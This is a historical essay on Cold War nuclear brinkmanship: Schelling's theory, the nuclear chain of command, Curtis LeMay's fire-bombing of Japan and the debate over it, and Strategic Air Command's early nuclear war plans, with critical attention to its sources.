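# Nuclear brinkmanship and personal judgement in the Cold War, from LeMay's doctrine to AI

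## Brinkmanship and the chain of command

Nuclear brinkmanship means pressing an opponent by raising the shared risk of a nuclear war that neither side wants. The United States and the Soviet Union both practised it during the Cold War, most famously in the October 1962 crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba. How close they came to war depended partly on their leaders and partly on people well below them. From 1948 to 1957, General Curtis LeMay led Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and later the land-based missiles, and his ideas about how to win wars went into the plans a president would have had to use. In 1962 and again in 1983, a few officers made decisions under pressure that some historians credit with preventing escalation. Researchers have recently put AI language models, which can recommend or take actions, into simulated nuclear crises, and people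 now cite the Cold War cases when arguing about whether machines should have any part in such decisions.

### What brinkmanship means

The word "brinkmanship" came out of a quarrel over a magazine interview. In January 1956 *Life* published an article by the reporter James Shepley on how John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, believed he had kept the peace. Dulles told Shepley that getting to the verge of war without getting into it was the "necessary art". Time's *Foreign Relations*, from the same month, lists his three cases. In 1953 Dulles warned China, through India's prime minister, that the United States would attack bases in Manchuria with atomic weapons unless the Communists signed a truce in Korea. In 1954 he let Beijing and Moscow know that the United States would act to keep Southeast Asia from falling. He also thought a resolution of Congress had deterred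 an attack on two islands off the Chinese coast in 1954–55.

In February, Adlai Stevenson, who became the Democratic presidential candidate that year, accused Dulles of "boasting of his brinkmanship". Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), an essay by Joshua Pollack, credits Stevenson with coining the word and points out that the enemy in all three cases was China, which then had no nuclear weapons. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons itself, though its Soviet ally could have. Dulles conceded that nobody could prove mathematically that his threats had worked, but called it "a pretty fair inference" that they had.

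In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains how brinkmanship works, starting from a problem with threats that would hurt both sides. If a government threatens a war that would destroy both itself and its enemy, and the enemy defies it, the government must either destroy itself or back down, and the enemy can guess which it will prefer. Saying only that it "may" go to war weakens the threat further, because this amounts to admitting that it can still choose not to.

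Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, he will convince nobody. He is more persuasive if he rocks the boat, because it may then tip over whether he wants it to or not. The danger has to be real, so a government cannot simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure of keeping control.

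Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that grows steeper, where a person may slip despite every effort to stay up and drag down anyone roped to him. Dulles's "verge" suggests instead the edge of a cliff, where a steady person can stand and look down. Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", a risk that its creator does not fully control. A crisis can also create such a risk without anyone planning it, because putting forces on alert makes an accident or a false alarm more dangerous. Surviving one crisis does not show that the risk was small.

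### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that conceding is a loss of 1 for a side and war is a loss of 20. Each further round of standing firm carries a 2% chance of war, and if war does not come, the side wins and has no loss. A total risk of *p* then has an expected loss of 20*p*, so the side should accept a total risk of up to 5%, where the expected loss equals the loss from conceding. Two rounds carry a risk of 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, an expected loss of 0.79. Three rounds carry a risk of 1 − 0.98³ = 5.88%, an expected loss of 1.18, so the side should stand firm for only two.

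The 5% follows from a formula in Schelling's book, which assigns a value of 0 to complying with a threat, 1 to defying it unpunished, and −*X* to disaster. The threatened side does better to comply once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *X*). Here *X* is 19, the distance between conceding and war, so the limit is 1/20. To make this side concede, an opponent must push the total risk past 5% without passing its own limit. If conceding would cost the opponent 2 instead of 1, its limit is 10%, so it can hold out for five rounds (a total risk of 9.61%) and should win. The side that cares more about the stakes can bear more risk, which is why theorists speak of a contest of resolve.

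Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a fuller model of this kind for the Cuban crisis and estimated that the outcome came very close to the brink. Such a model can be no more reliable than its guesses about costs, and the small example here has worse problems.

Nobody in a real crisis knows the risk of each round, which the example puts at 2%. Schelling's slope is irregular, and neither the people on it nor the onlookers can tell how great the risk is. A small error is enough to spoil the plan, since two rounds at 3% each carry a total risk of 5.91%. In the example, the side also sets its limit at the start and keeps to it. A government that has come through two rounds may instead reason that one more adds only 2%, an expected cost of 0.4 against 1 for conceding, and it may reason the same way after the next. Ten rounds at 2% each carry a total risk of about 18%.

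In the example, war occurs with a fixed probability and nobody decides to start it. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), make this their main objection to the theory. Unless a state has built a machine that retaliates by itself, which the Soviet Union came closest to doing, some leader still has to choose war after the accident or false alarm. The political scientist Robert Powell had concluded that the threat therefore depends on someone acting irrationally, and that if such an act is implausible, nothing has been left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders, being human, may overreact to an accident, lose their tempers under provocation, or misread what an adversary's subordinates have done, and that each side's fear of the other doing so gives the threat its force.

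This seems right, though it departs from Schelling less than they suggest. He had listed panic, madness, misjudgement and the "emotional ability" of leaders among his sources of chance. The historian Marc Trachtenberg raises a deeper objection. As RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* presents it, the whole strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, caused by statesmen losing control of events. Theory cannot settle whether that possibility was ever strong; that requires evidence of what officers, crews and machines did when something went wrong.

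### From sensor to crew

Schelling attributed part of the risk to what he called the imperfect process of decision. A hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. An officer who acts on delegated authority, he wrote, "cannot necessarily reproduce the decision" that a president would have reached after consultation.

A launch decision passes through five stages: sensor, duty officer, commander, political leader and crew. The present American arrangement consists, by some estimates, of about 250 systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress. Radars track incoming missiles, and satellites detect the heat of a launch. The service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes a rule called dual phenomenology, under which an assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles. A fault in one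 kind of sensor should therefore not produce a convincing false alarm by itself.

If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and military advisers. The advisers assess the attack and the commander of the nuclear forces explains the options, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the advisers nor Congress have to agree (*Defense Primer*, 2020). General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, told Congress in 2021 that he belonged to the "chain of communication" (quoted in *Defense Primer*, 2021). Officers in his position advise and pass on orders. The president's order then goes out to bombers, submarines and missile silos, where at least two people must act together to carry it out.

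| Stage | How a person can stop a launch | How a person or a fault can help start one |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | An operator notices a fault | A fault produces a false warning, a report of an attack that is not happening |
| Duty officer | Judges the warning false, or waits for a second source | Passes a false warning up as real |
| Commander | Advises the leader to wait | Raises the alert, urges a strike, or fires under predelegation (permission, given in advance, to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions) |
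| Political leader | Gives no order | Orders a launch, with or without a warning |
| Crew | Refuses the order or doubts that it is genuine | Fires without an order, if no lock or colleague prevents it |

These powers differ greatly in reach. A duty officer who correctly dismisses a false warning may end the matter before a president hears of it. A missile crew that refuses an order stops only its own missiles, and other crews may still launch theirs. A president can start a launch alone, but a lower-ranking officer can usually cause one only if other people also fail.

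The chain of command was looser and slower when LeMay took over SAC. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), an official history that stayed secret until 1992, describes how missiles changed it. Bombers take hours to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, but a missile takes about half an hour, so the arrival of intercontinental missiles in 1957 disrupted existing methods of control. SAC put more and more of its force on fifteen-minute alert. It also adopted "positive control" for bombers already in the air, under which they would turn back unless ordered to go on.

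### Always and never

Positive control was meant to ensure that nuclear weapons would always fire when a legitimate authority ordered it, even after a surprise attack, and would never fire otherwise, whether through accident, theft or an officer's private decision. If retaliation were not assured, an enemy might hope to escape it. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma, as War on the Rocks recounts in *When the World's at Stake*. Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear accidents, wrote that political authorities had asked the military commands "to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

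Most measures that prevent unauthorised nuclear use make authorised use less certain, and vice versa. A permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code, stops a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew if the capital is destroyed and the code never arrives. Predelegation, which authorises commanders in advance, lets them act without the capital but puts the decision in more hands. A National Security Council paper of March 1956, reproduced in the historian Alex Wellerstein's document collection The President and the Bomb, left room for predelegation. It reserved nuclear use to the president and added that he would determine any authorisation "given in advance".

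In brinkmanship, the threat that leaves something to chance depends on the possibility that safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use will fail. A government that perfected its safeguards would remove much of the danger it was using to frighten its opponent, so one that relied on that danger would have a reason to leave some of it in place.

### Preemption and preventive war

Both demands become harder to meet if one side considers striking first. Preemption means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is under way or about to begin. Preventive war means starting a war when no attack is imminent, because the enemy will probably be stronger later. People often confuse the two, but the difference is important for understanding LeMay, whose planning for SAC relied on preemption.

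A government that preempts relies on signs of an imminent attack, so a false warning or a misread exercise can lead it to strike by mistake, when an hour's delay might have shown that the signs were wrong. Schelling explained the logic of preemption with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think that the other is about to shoot in self-defence, which is itself a reason to shoot first. Two governments that would both prefer peace can reason themselves into war in the same way if striking first carries an advantage.

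The case for preventive war can rest on a forecast alone. NSC 68, an American policy paper of 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating attack by 1954. Wainstein and colleagues record that the estimate added to concern about air defence and warning. Someone inclined to preventive war could have taken the same estimate as a reason to strike first. Better radar would not have answered that argument, because the argument did not depend on an attack being under way.

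Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack and before the warheads arrive. A side that does this believes it is firing second, but if the warning is false, it has fired first.

### What the history rests on

Even the record of the Dulles interview is uncertain. Henry Luce, the editor-in-chief of *Life*, declared that the magazine was responsible for the article's substance and wording, according to *"Brink of War" Article*, a report from Washington in the newspaper archive Papers Past. *Time* reported that Dulles disclaimed authorship at a press conference but stood by his statements "from the standpoint of their substance". The interview is therefore a safer guide to his general position than to his exact words.

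The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is better documented because President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings. The tapes preserve what people said, in what order and in what tone. But they cover only the rooms with microphones, and Kennedy, unlike most of the others, knew he was being recorded.

Declassified papers were written at the time and often show exactly what a government had authorised, but officials choose which ones to release. Wainstein and colleagues worked from "selected records" of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. They had to treat Soviet command and control in a separate study that drew on intelligence material. A paper may also record a permission without showing whether anyone used it. The National Security Council text of 1956 allows for authorisation in advance but names no commander who received it.

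Memoirs and late interviews are the weakest of these records, but sometimes they are the only ones. The Eisenhower Library's *Shepley, James R. (OH-51)* (1980), for instance, is the guide to an interview in which Shepley looked back on the coining of "brinkmanship". Much of what we know about Soviet officers in 1962 and 1983 comes from recollections that appeared years or decades later, some from a single witness who by then knew how events had turned out. Such an account may well be true, but it deserves more trust when a log, a tape or a second witness who had not heard the first supports it.

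## LeMay's idea of how wars are won, 1942–1945

LeMay's actions between 1942 and 1945 are much better documented than his beliefs, and historians can use the record of what he did to check what he and others later said he thought.

### Straight and level over Europe

LeMay reached England in late 1942 as a lieutenant colonel commanding the 305th Bomb Group, a B-17 unit with half-trained crews. American pilots were then making short, abrupt runs at their targets and swerving to throw off German gunners' aim. LeMay went through his group's data and found that more than half the bombs were falling wide, according to HistoryNet's profile (2009). He also concluded that swerving did not help a B-17 survive. He ordered steady seven-minute approaches, which his crews considered suicidal.

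He led the first such mission himself, over Saint-Nazaire in November 1942. His group hit twice as many targets as any other and lost no bombers. One raid proves little, but the group continued to destroy more than the others while losing fewer aircraft, and the rest of the Eighth Air Force gradually adopted his methods. A run that looked more dangerous could mean fewer losses overall if the bombs hit and crews didn't have to attack the same target again.

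Robert McNamara, later Secretary of Defense, was a statistics officer under LeMay. In the documentary *The Fog of War*, which Isegoria's *LeMay was focused on only one thing* transcribes in part, he said that LeMay was the only senior air commander he knew who "focused solely on the loss of his crews per unit of target destruction". That measure did not include harm to the people living around the target. By the same measure, LeMay's raid on an aircraft factory at Regensburg in August 1943 went badly. He led 146 bombers and lost 24, about one in six, yet German production was running at full pace again the next month.

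### From precision bombing to fire

American air doctrine before the war called for daylight attacks from high altitude on a few key factories, whose loss would cripple the enemy's economy. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, said in 1940 that using fire bombs against cities was "contrary to our national policy". *Improvised Destruction* (Ralph, 2006) traces how he came to accept it. Arnold had staked his reputation on the B-29, a bomber that cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $2 billion for the atomic bomb. He also wanted an air force independent of the army, and he needed results to justify both. In January 1945 he put LeMay in charge of the B-29s in the Mariana Islands, replacing Haywood Hansell, who had helped write the prewar doctrine.

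LeMay did no better at first. Craven and Cate's *The Army Air Forces in World War II* (1953), the official history, explains why. Strong winds at high altitude threw off the bombers' aim, and after 19 January no mission had clear skies over its target. The share of bombs landing within 3,000 feet of the aiming point ranged from zero to 17%. With the equipment and crews available, radar bombing through cloud was only accurate enough to hit an area, and fire did more damage to the wooden districts of a Japanese city than high explosive did.

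Historians disagree about how far anyone planned the fire raids. Searle (2002), in *It Made a Lot of Sense to Kill Skilled Workers*, argues that they resulted from months of systematic preparation and were inevitable by late 1944. Ralph disputes this and describes a series of improvisations by LeMay, a field commander whose superiors wanted results and asked few questions. Ralph takes LeMay's 1970 remark "I had to do something" as his motto.

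The official history partly supports each of them. Staff officers had studied fire attacks since 1943, and the military had tested incendiaries on model Japanese houses. Arnold's target directive of 19 February 1945 raised attacks on cities to second priority, behind precision attacks on engine factories. But LeMay himself, then a 38-year-old general, decided to attack at night from low altitude. He issued the field orders one day before the raid, and Arnold learned of the new tactics only that day.

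### The Tokyo raid of 9–10 March 1945

LeMay sent 334 bombers to Tokyo at between 4,900 and 9,200 feet. Flying low reduced strain on the engines, improved accuracy and allowed each aircraft to carry about six tons of bombs. He also proposed leaving the bombers' gun ammunition behind, which freed about 3,200 pounds per aircraft. Some of his anti-aircraft experts thought the low approach was suicidal. But LeMay judged that Japanese guns lacked good radar, and he knew that guns alone had brought down only two of his command's B-29s for certain. Intelligence also estimated that Japan had only two night-fighter units.

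The target was a rectangle about four miles by three. Craven and Cate give its density as 103,000 people to the square mile, which implies a population of about 1.2 million. The leading aircraft dropped napalm bombs, meant to start fires that would tie up the fire engines. The others aimed at those fires and dropped clusters of small oil bombs, spaced to put at least 25 tons, or 8,333 bombs, on each square mile. Wind spread the fires, and Tokyo's fire chief reported that the situation was out of control within thirty minutes.

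The fire burned out 15.8 square miles and left about a million people homeless. The force lost 14 bombers, or 4.2% of its planes, so the raid was an enormous success by the measure McNamara described.

Japanese officials listed 83,793 dead, which is probably too low, since the fire consumed whole districts and the city needed twenty-five days to clear the bodies. Ralph uses a figure of about 100,000, from the middle of the range that historians give. A New York Journal of Books review of *Black Snow*, a book on the raid, gives 105,000. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, estimated 80,000 to 120,000 in an interview with The Real News Network.

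Estimates of deaths in the whole campaign, which burned more than sixty cities, differ far more. HistoryNet gives about 330,000, while *War Crimes in Europe and Japan, 1943-1945* (2017) quotes an estimate of about 900,000 from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official post-war study.

LeMay's stated reasons were practical. While he waited for the bombers to return, he told St. Clair McKelway, his public relations officer, that a commander had to stay "at least one punch ahead of the other guy". He told the press that the attack would have served its purpose if it shortened the war by a single day.

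### The remark about killing enough people

The sentence most often quoted as LeMay's creed is "You've got to kill people, and when you've killed enough they stop fighting." The historian Richard Rhodes printed it in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) and again in *The General and World War III*, a 1995 *New Yorker* article. The article introduces it only with "he once said" and gives no date, occasion or listener. The quotation is therefore second-hand, and its first appearance in print remains untraced.

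Ellsberg told a similar story about his colleague Sam Cohen, who designed the neutron bomb. Cohen was present when the Air Force's head of research asked LeMay how large a bomb he needed, and LeMay answered that one bomb should be enough for Russia. Afterwards LeMay took Cohen into another room and told him, "War is killing people. When you kill enough of them, the other guy quits."

This version was third-hand when it was printed, and the wording differs. LeMay may have often said such things, or one anecdote may have changed as people retold it. Cohen's story is also set in the hydrogen bomb era. Neither version is good evidence of what LeMay thought on the night of the Tokyo raid.

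His memoir, *Mission with LeMay* (1965), is closer to his own words, though he wrote it with the novelist MacKinlay Kantor and later blamed Kantor for its most notorious phrase, about bombing North Vietnam "into the Stone Age". Wikiquote's *Curtis LeMay* quotes several passages with page numbers. In one, he argues that it is "more immoral to use less force than necessary" than to use more, because too little force prolongs the struggle and kills more people. In another, he says of war, "The quicker you stop it, the more lives you save."

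In advice on Vietnam that Humanities Texas reproduces, LeMay explained why an enemy would give in: "If you make it too expensive for them, they will stop." He proposed oil stores as the targets.

The memoir and the famous remark both reflect the belief that enough damage makes an enemy quit. But the memoir emphasizes speed and cost, and LeMay claimed in its foreword to have "sought to slaughter as few civilians as possible". The remark alone suggests that LeMay measured success by the number of dead, which the memoir does not support.

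### Was it attrition?

LeMay's campaign fits the definition of attrition, which is winning by inflicting losses until the enemy cannot or will not go on. He burned one city after another and tracked both the destruction and his own losses. In a book extract posted by Barnes & Noble, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes LeMay forecasting the end of the war by working out when he would run out of targets. HistoryNet calls the Pacific campaign "a war of attrition spiked with terror".

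Attrition usually suggests a slower process, in which each side wears the other down over years. The official history uses the word in that sense for a plan that LeMay's raids displaced, the "long-range attritional campaign" against Japanese steel that Arnold's target committee had recommended in 1943. LeMay wanted the damage to come quickly. A 1943 intelligence study had estimated that 1,700 tons of incendiaries landing on target could burn out the industrial areas of twenty cities. LeMay's bombers dropped 1,665 tons on Tokyo in one night.

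LeMay later spoke of slow war with contempt. Looking back on Korea, he said in an interview that the United States had killed perhaps a fifth of the population over three years. This "seemed to be acceptable to everybody", he said, but killing "a few people at the start right away" had not been. He accepted that losses decide wars and wanted them inflicted quickly rather than spread out, as they are in attrition as most people understand it. The nuclear war plan he made at SAC reflected this view by compressing the destruction into hours.

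LeMay's approach also differs from brinkmanship because he relied on damage already done, not only on the risk of more. A commander who believes that holding back prolongs the killing will see little merit in raising the pressure gradually.

### Whether burning cities made Japan surrender

The case for the raids begins with the alternative, an invasion of Japan that would have killed a great many people on both sides, though estimates varied widely. Each month of war also killed people in the countries Japan occupied. Japan had spread much of its war production among small workshops in residential districts, where precision bombing could not reach it. *US Firebombed Tokyo as Last Option* defends the Tokyo raid for this reason, comparing it to setting a field alight to destroy a few blades of grass. LeMay believed fire raids could have ended the war by themselves. Kantaro Suzuki, Japan's prime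 minister at the surrender, told American interrogators that the B-29 raids alone had convinced him that Japan should seek peace.

Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilian nuclear strategists, doubted that bombing cities had this effect. In *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), he argued that bombing had lowered German civilians' morale, but that they had no political way to act on their discontent. They lived in a police state and had to work to eat, so they kept working.

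He had another objection, which applies directly to LeMay's preference for doing everything at once. A government can save a city by surrendering only if the city is still standing, so bombs held in reserve may coerce better than bombs already dropped. LeMay's command made some use of such threats. By August 1945 his aircraft were dropping leaflets that named eleven cities, warned that four would soon be destroyed, and urged the Japanese to demand new leaders who would end the war. But LeMay expected to win by the time he ran out of targets, so he had no plan to spare any.

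The political scientist Robert Pape made the broader case against city bombing in *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of more than thirty air campaigns. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians so that their government will yield, from denial, which convinces a government that its military strategy cannot succeed. He found that punishment rarely works, because governments will let their people suffer a great deal for important aims. He argued that Japan's leaders surrendered when they saw that they could not hold the home islands. The blockade had crippled their forces, and the Soviet attack in August showed how quickly a Japanese army could collapse. In his view, they would have surrendered at about the same time without the fire raids.

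Defenders of the raids can argue that punishment and denial are hard to separate when the same fire destroys houses and workshops. Suzuki's testimony also counts against Pape, although Suzuki was speaking to the victors, and two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war had given him other reasons to stop fighting. Even the blockade was partly LeMay's work, since his B-29s laid some 12,000 mines in Japanese waters, but this supports the case for air power in general rather than for burning cities.

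The timing of Japan's surrender does not fit LeMay's idea well. American bombers burned Tokyo in March 1945 and dozens of other cities after it, yet Japan fought on until August. The raids may well have shortened the war, by weakening production or by persuading some of the men around the emperor, but five months of them did not end it. LeMay's famous remark cannot be proved wrong, because nobody can say how many deaths would be "enough", and if the enemy is still fighting, one can always say that the bombers have not yet killed enough people.

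### The moral dispute

Many American officers had thought attacking civilians was wrong. In a January 1945 letter that Ralph quotes, Ira Eaker, who had commanded the Eighth Air Force, warned a fellow general against "throwing the strategic bomber against the man in the street" in Germany. Two months later the air force bombed civilians in Japan with little debate.

LeMay justified his bombing in inconsistent ways. His report on the Tokyo mission stated that its object "was not to bomb indiscriminately civilian populations". A hostile review in The New York Review of Books noted that his memoir called his targets military and the attacks "justified morally". Yet after the war he told the historian Michael Sherry that "There are no innocent civilians", because a nation at war is fighting a people and no longer just an army. If no civilians were innocent, he would have had no reason to claim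 that he had tried to spare them.

Critics make legal as well as moral arguments. *War Crimes in Europe and Japan* bases its case on the Hague Convention of 1907, which forbade the bombardment of undefended towns. Tokyo had anti-aircraft guns and fighters, so that clause is a weaker basis for criticism than the fact that the plan set fire to districts where over a million people lived. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had served on the Strategic Bombing Survey, told Congress in 1949 that such bombing was "random mass slaughter", though he was also defending the navy's budget against spending on air force bombers. LeMay's biographer Warren Kozak, in *Curtis LeMay and the Tragedy of War*, concedes that LeMay ordered the deaths of more civilians than any other American, but argues that a nation in peril must put a forceful defence first.

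The critics' favourite quotation comes from LeMay himself. According to Rhodes, he told a cadet years later that if he had lost the war he "would have been tried as a war criminal". McNamara reported the same thought in *The Fog of War*, and in Ellsberg's retelling LeMay included McNamara among the accused. LeMay was predicting what a victorious Japan would have done and did not say that such a verdict would have been just, but McNamara did, adding, "I think he's right."

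## LeMay's plan for nuclear war, 1948–1957

When LeMay took over SAC in the autumn of 1948, it could not have bombed the Soviet Union as he had bombed Japan. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Jones, 1986* (1986), General David Jones, later the country's most senior officer, remembered American military capability in those years as "almost zero". By 1957, when LeMay left, SAC had 224,000 airmen and nearly 2,000 bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LeMay and the "Airpower Battle"* (2008). It also had plans to drop most of its bombs within hours.

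### Ready on the first day

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, told LeMay to get SAC ready to fight and left the details to him. Vandenberg also warned him that new units usually do badly in their first battle and that SAC must not, according to a later interview with LeMay that Meilinger (2012) cites in *Bomber*.

LeMay began by showing his crews how poorly they performed. He ordered every bomber to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, from high altitude, by radar, at night and in poor weather. He later said that not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. SAC's official history gives a milder account. In one group of 15 B-36s, the largest American bombers, six turned back and three more could not make their mock drops because their radar broke down. The average miss was two miles. Meilinger warns that most stories about LeMay are apocryphal, but this one has a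 documented basis, even though LeMay may have exaggerated it.

LeMay then made training as close to the war plan as he could. LeMay (1954), a secret lecture at the National War College titled *The Strategic Air Command*, described how his best crews were each assigned a target in the Soviet Union and studied it daily. They flew practice runs against American cities while radar stations calculated where their bombs would have fallen. Good crews won promotion on the spot and lost it if their scores slipped. Between 1949 and 1953 the typical radar bombing error fell from about 6,000 feet to about 1,500. This was accurate enough, because SAC's planners assumed an atomic bomb had a destructive radius of 5,000 feet.

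LeMay also called surprise drills at night and at weekends to see how fast the bombers could leave their bases. Half of them got away with two hours' notice, and 80 to 90% with five or six hours. *The SAC Mentality* (Deaile, 2007), a dissertation on the command's culture, concludes that SAC under LeMay considered itself already at war rather than training for one.

LeMay based his case for a single massive opening blow on the Second World War. He told the War College that the Allies had dropped only 17% of their tonnage on Germany in the first three years of bombing and the rest in the final year, because they had needed that long to build a decisive force. In the next war, he expected each side to destroy the other's aircraft factories, so SAC would have to fight with what it had on the first day. Atomic weapons made that possible. LeMay claimed that SAC could do more damage in one mission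 than all the bombing of Germany and Japan had done. His older belief that a quick war kills fewer people also favored such a blow.

### The plan of April 1950

LeMay did not have such a force in 1950. At a conference of air force commanders in Puerto Rico that April, Strategic Air Command (1950) presented its part of a war plan called Off Tackle. The command had 512 bombers, half of which could carry an atomic bomb.

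The plan's timetable began on E-Day, the day the order to execute it arrived. Large movements overseas would begin the next day. Bombers would stop at storage sites to collect atomic bombs, and by the fifth day 349 bombers, 48 reconnaissance aircraft and 81 fighters would have reached eight bases in Britain. The first atomic strike would come on the sixth day.

That strike called for 201 bombers from Britain and 10 B-36s from North America. Of the 201, 112 would take a northern route past southern Scandinavia and Finland and cross the Soviet border north-east of Leningrad. The other 89 would fly over France, Italy and the Balkans to the Black Sea. Both groups would cross the border at the same moment so that Soviet fighters could not deal with them in turn. Each plane with an atomic bomb would fly with two to four supporting bombers, so most of the aircraft were there to confuse the defences.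 The bombers from Britain would hit 26 target areas in about four hours, while the B-36s struck six more. A second strike would follow by the ninth day, and SAC hoped to finish all 123 targets in thirty days.

SAC's briefers admitted several weaknesses. They had target material for only 60 of the 123 targets and would have to photograph the rest after the war began. Three of the British bases had runways too short for loaded bombers, and there were too few fighters to escort the bombers. LeMay's opening attack would still have taken a month and begun almost a week after the order, so a president could, in principle, have cancelled it four days after ordering it.

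### The briefing of March 1954

On 15 March 1954, Major General A. J. Old, SAC's director of operations, briefed about thirty officers from all the services at SAC headquarters in Omaha. LeMay then took questions for half an hour. Three days later, a navy captain wrote up his notes in the U.S. Navy's *Briefing given to the representatives of all services at SAC Headquarters* (1954).

Old explained that the size of the attack depended on how much of the force had moved overseas beforehand. SAC could drop about 200 bombs if its bombers flew from bases in the United States and tankers refuelled them on the way. If the tankers deployed abroad first, the number rose to about 400. If the bombers deployed as well, they could approach from many directions, reach the Soviet radar screen together and drop 600 to 750 bombs. About two hours would pass between the first radar contact and the last bomb.

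Old showed this best case on a series of maps at half-hour intervals, with lines closing on the centre of Russia and stars marking the bombs. The captain's "final impression" was that virtually all of Russia would be "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours". The phrase is the captain's own, though people often quote it as SAC's description of its plan. The National Security Archive identifies him as W. B. Moore in its entry *A Smoking Radiating Ruin at the End of Two Hours* (Moore, 1954). The historian David Alan Rosenberg made the phrase famous when he published the memo in *International Security* in the winter of 1981–82.

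Moore's service competed with SAC for money and targets, and he noted drily that nobody at the briefing raised the morality or the long-term effects of such an attack. But LeMay had shown the War College the same half-hourly maps in January, so Moore did not invent the attack's two-hour length. LeMay had called it "the ideal way, of course, to strike Russia".

The number of bombers is less certain. Moore's total of 735 assumes five wings of 30 B-36s and thirteen wings of 45 B-47s, the new jet bombers. But that requires 585 B-47s, and in January LeMay had counted only 351. Either older propeller bombers made up part of the force, or some of the 735 were not yet available.

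| | April 1950 | March 1954, best case |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers in the first strike | 211 | 735 |
| Atomic bombs | No total given | 600–750 |
| Targets | 32 in the first strike, 123 in thirty days | Up to 1,700 aiming points in one current plan |
| Start of the strike | Sixth day | After bombers and tankers have moved overseas |
| Time from border to last target | About four hours | About two hours |

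### Who chose the targets

The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave SAC three tasks. Bravo, the first priority, was to destroy Soviet nuclear forces. Romeo was to slow the Soviet armies' advance, and Delta was to wreck the industry that supplied them. SAC planned for 1,700 aiming points, 409 of them airfields, far more than the Joint Chiefs had assigned. Old wasn't worried about how many bombs the Chiefs had allotted to SAC, "because we know we will get the weapons when the bell rings". Bombers would hit Bravo and Delta targets as they came to them, striking airfields and cities in the same two-hour attack.

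LeMay wanted a single list of every target in the Soviet Union, ranked by how much destroying each would help win a war, with a specific command assigned to each. He complained at the War College that he could never find out what the navy meant to do. A navy captain in the audience objected that SAC's planners had received bomb types and aiming points at a conference the previous summer. LeMay answered that he had yet to "pin down one definite target" the navy would hit. The quarrel lasted until the first joint plan, SIOP-62, at the end of the decade.

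### What the attack would have done

In 1955 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group estimated what all American atomic attacks would do, including those by the navy and by commanders in Europe and Asia. Its *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12* put casualties in the Soviet bloc at 77 million, including 60 million deaths. The United States would attack 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities and kill between 75 and 84% of the people in them.

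The analysts assumed that every American bomb would reach its release point, which they called their "most unrealistic" assumption. They had orders not to ask whether this was feasible. The death toll is therefore closer to an upper limit for that year's plans than to a forecast, although the analysts also warned that simultaneous attacks might do more harm than adding up the individual attacks suggested.

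Even on that assumption, the attack would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. Bombs would fall on 645 airfields, but some 320 emergency airfields would escape, about 240 of them also free of fallout. The analysts estimated that the Soviets had 284 atomic weapons. If only 5% of Soviet bombers survived, they could still carry 75 of those weapons to the United States. The Soviet armies could break through in Central Europe in one or two months and would have supplies for four to seven, although LeMay had told the officers at Omaha that thirty days was long enough to plan for.

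The analysts also tried to find out whether such losses would make the Soviets stop fighting, as LeMay's idea of war predicted. They consulted Max Millikan, a social scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who consulted eight other scholars. None of them knew of any basis for an estimate. Although the projected death toll was 60 million, its effect on the enemy's will to fight remained "a matter of judgment".

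### The case for striking first

LeMay based his argument for preemption on the Soviet Union's new ability to launch an atomic attack. He told the War College that when he took over SAC, the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, so he could ignore the old rule that an air force must win the air battle before doing anything else. By 1954 it had bombs and aircraft to carry them, so the rule applied again.

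He doubted that anyone could win that battle over American cities. Before an exercise in July 1953, SAC secretly flew bombers out of the country, some over Mexico without permission, then turned them back toward American targets as soon as the exercise began. By SAC's account, the defenders earned credit for half a "kill" against 99 attackers before the bombs dropped. Moore wanted to hear the defenders' side, but if SAC's account was even roughly right, Soviet bombers would get through to American cities too.

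SAC's aircraft were also in danger on the ground. Old showed estimates of SAC's losses in a Soviet attack, under conditions neither especially good nor especially bad for the attacker. SAC would lose 69% of its force with no warning, 23% with two hours' warning, and 10% with six hours'.

So LeMay concluded that the best defence was to destroy Soviet bombers before they took off, and he looked forward to bombing all of their roughly 600 airfields in the first attack. The Pentagon's analysts supported him, finding that the American offensive might do little to reduce the atomic attack on the United States if the Soviets launched before American bombs fell. A side that saw the other preparing to attack would therefore have to strike before the preparations were complete.

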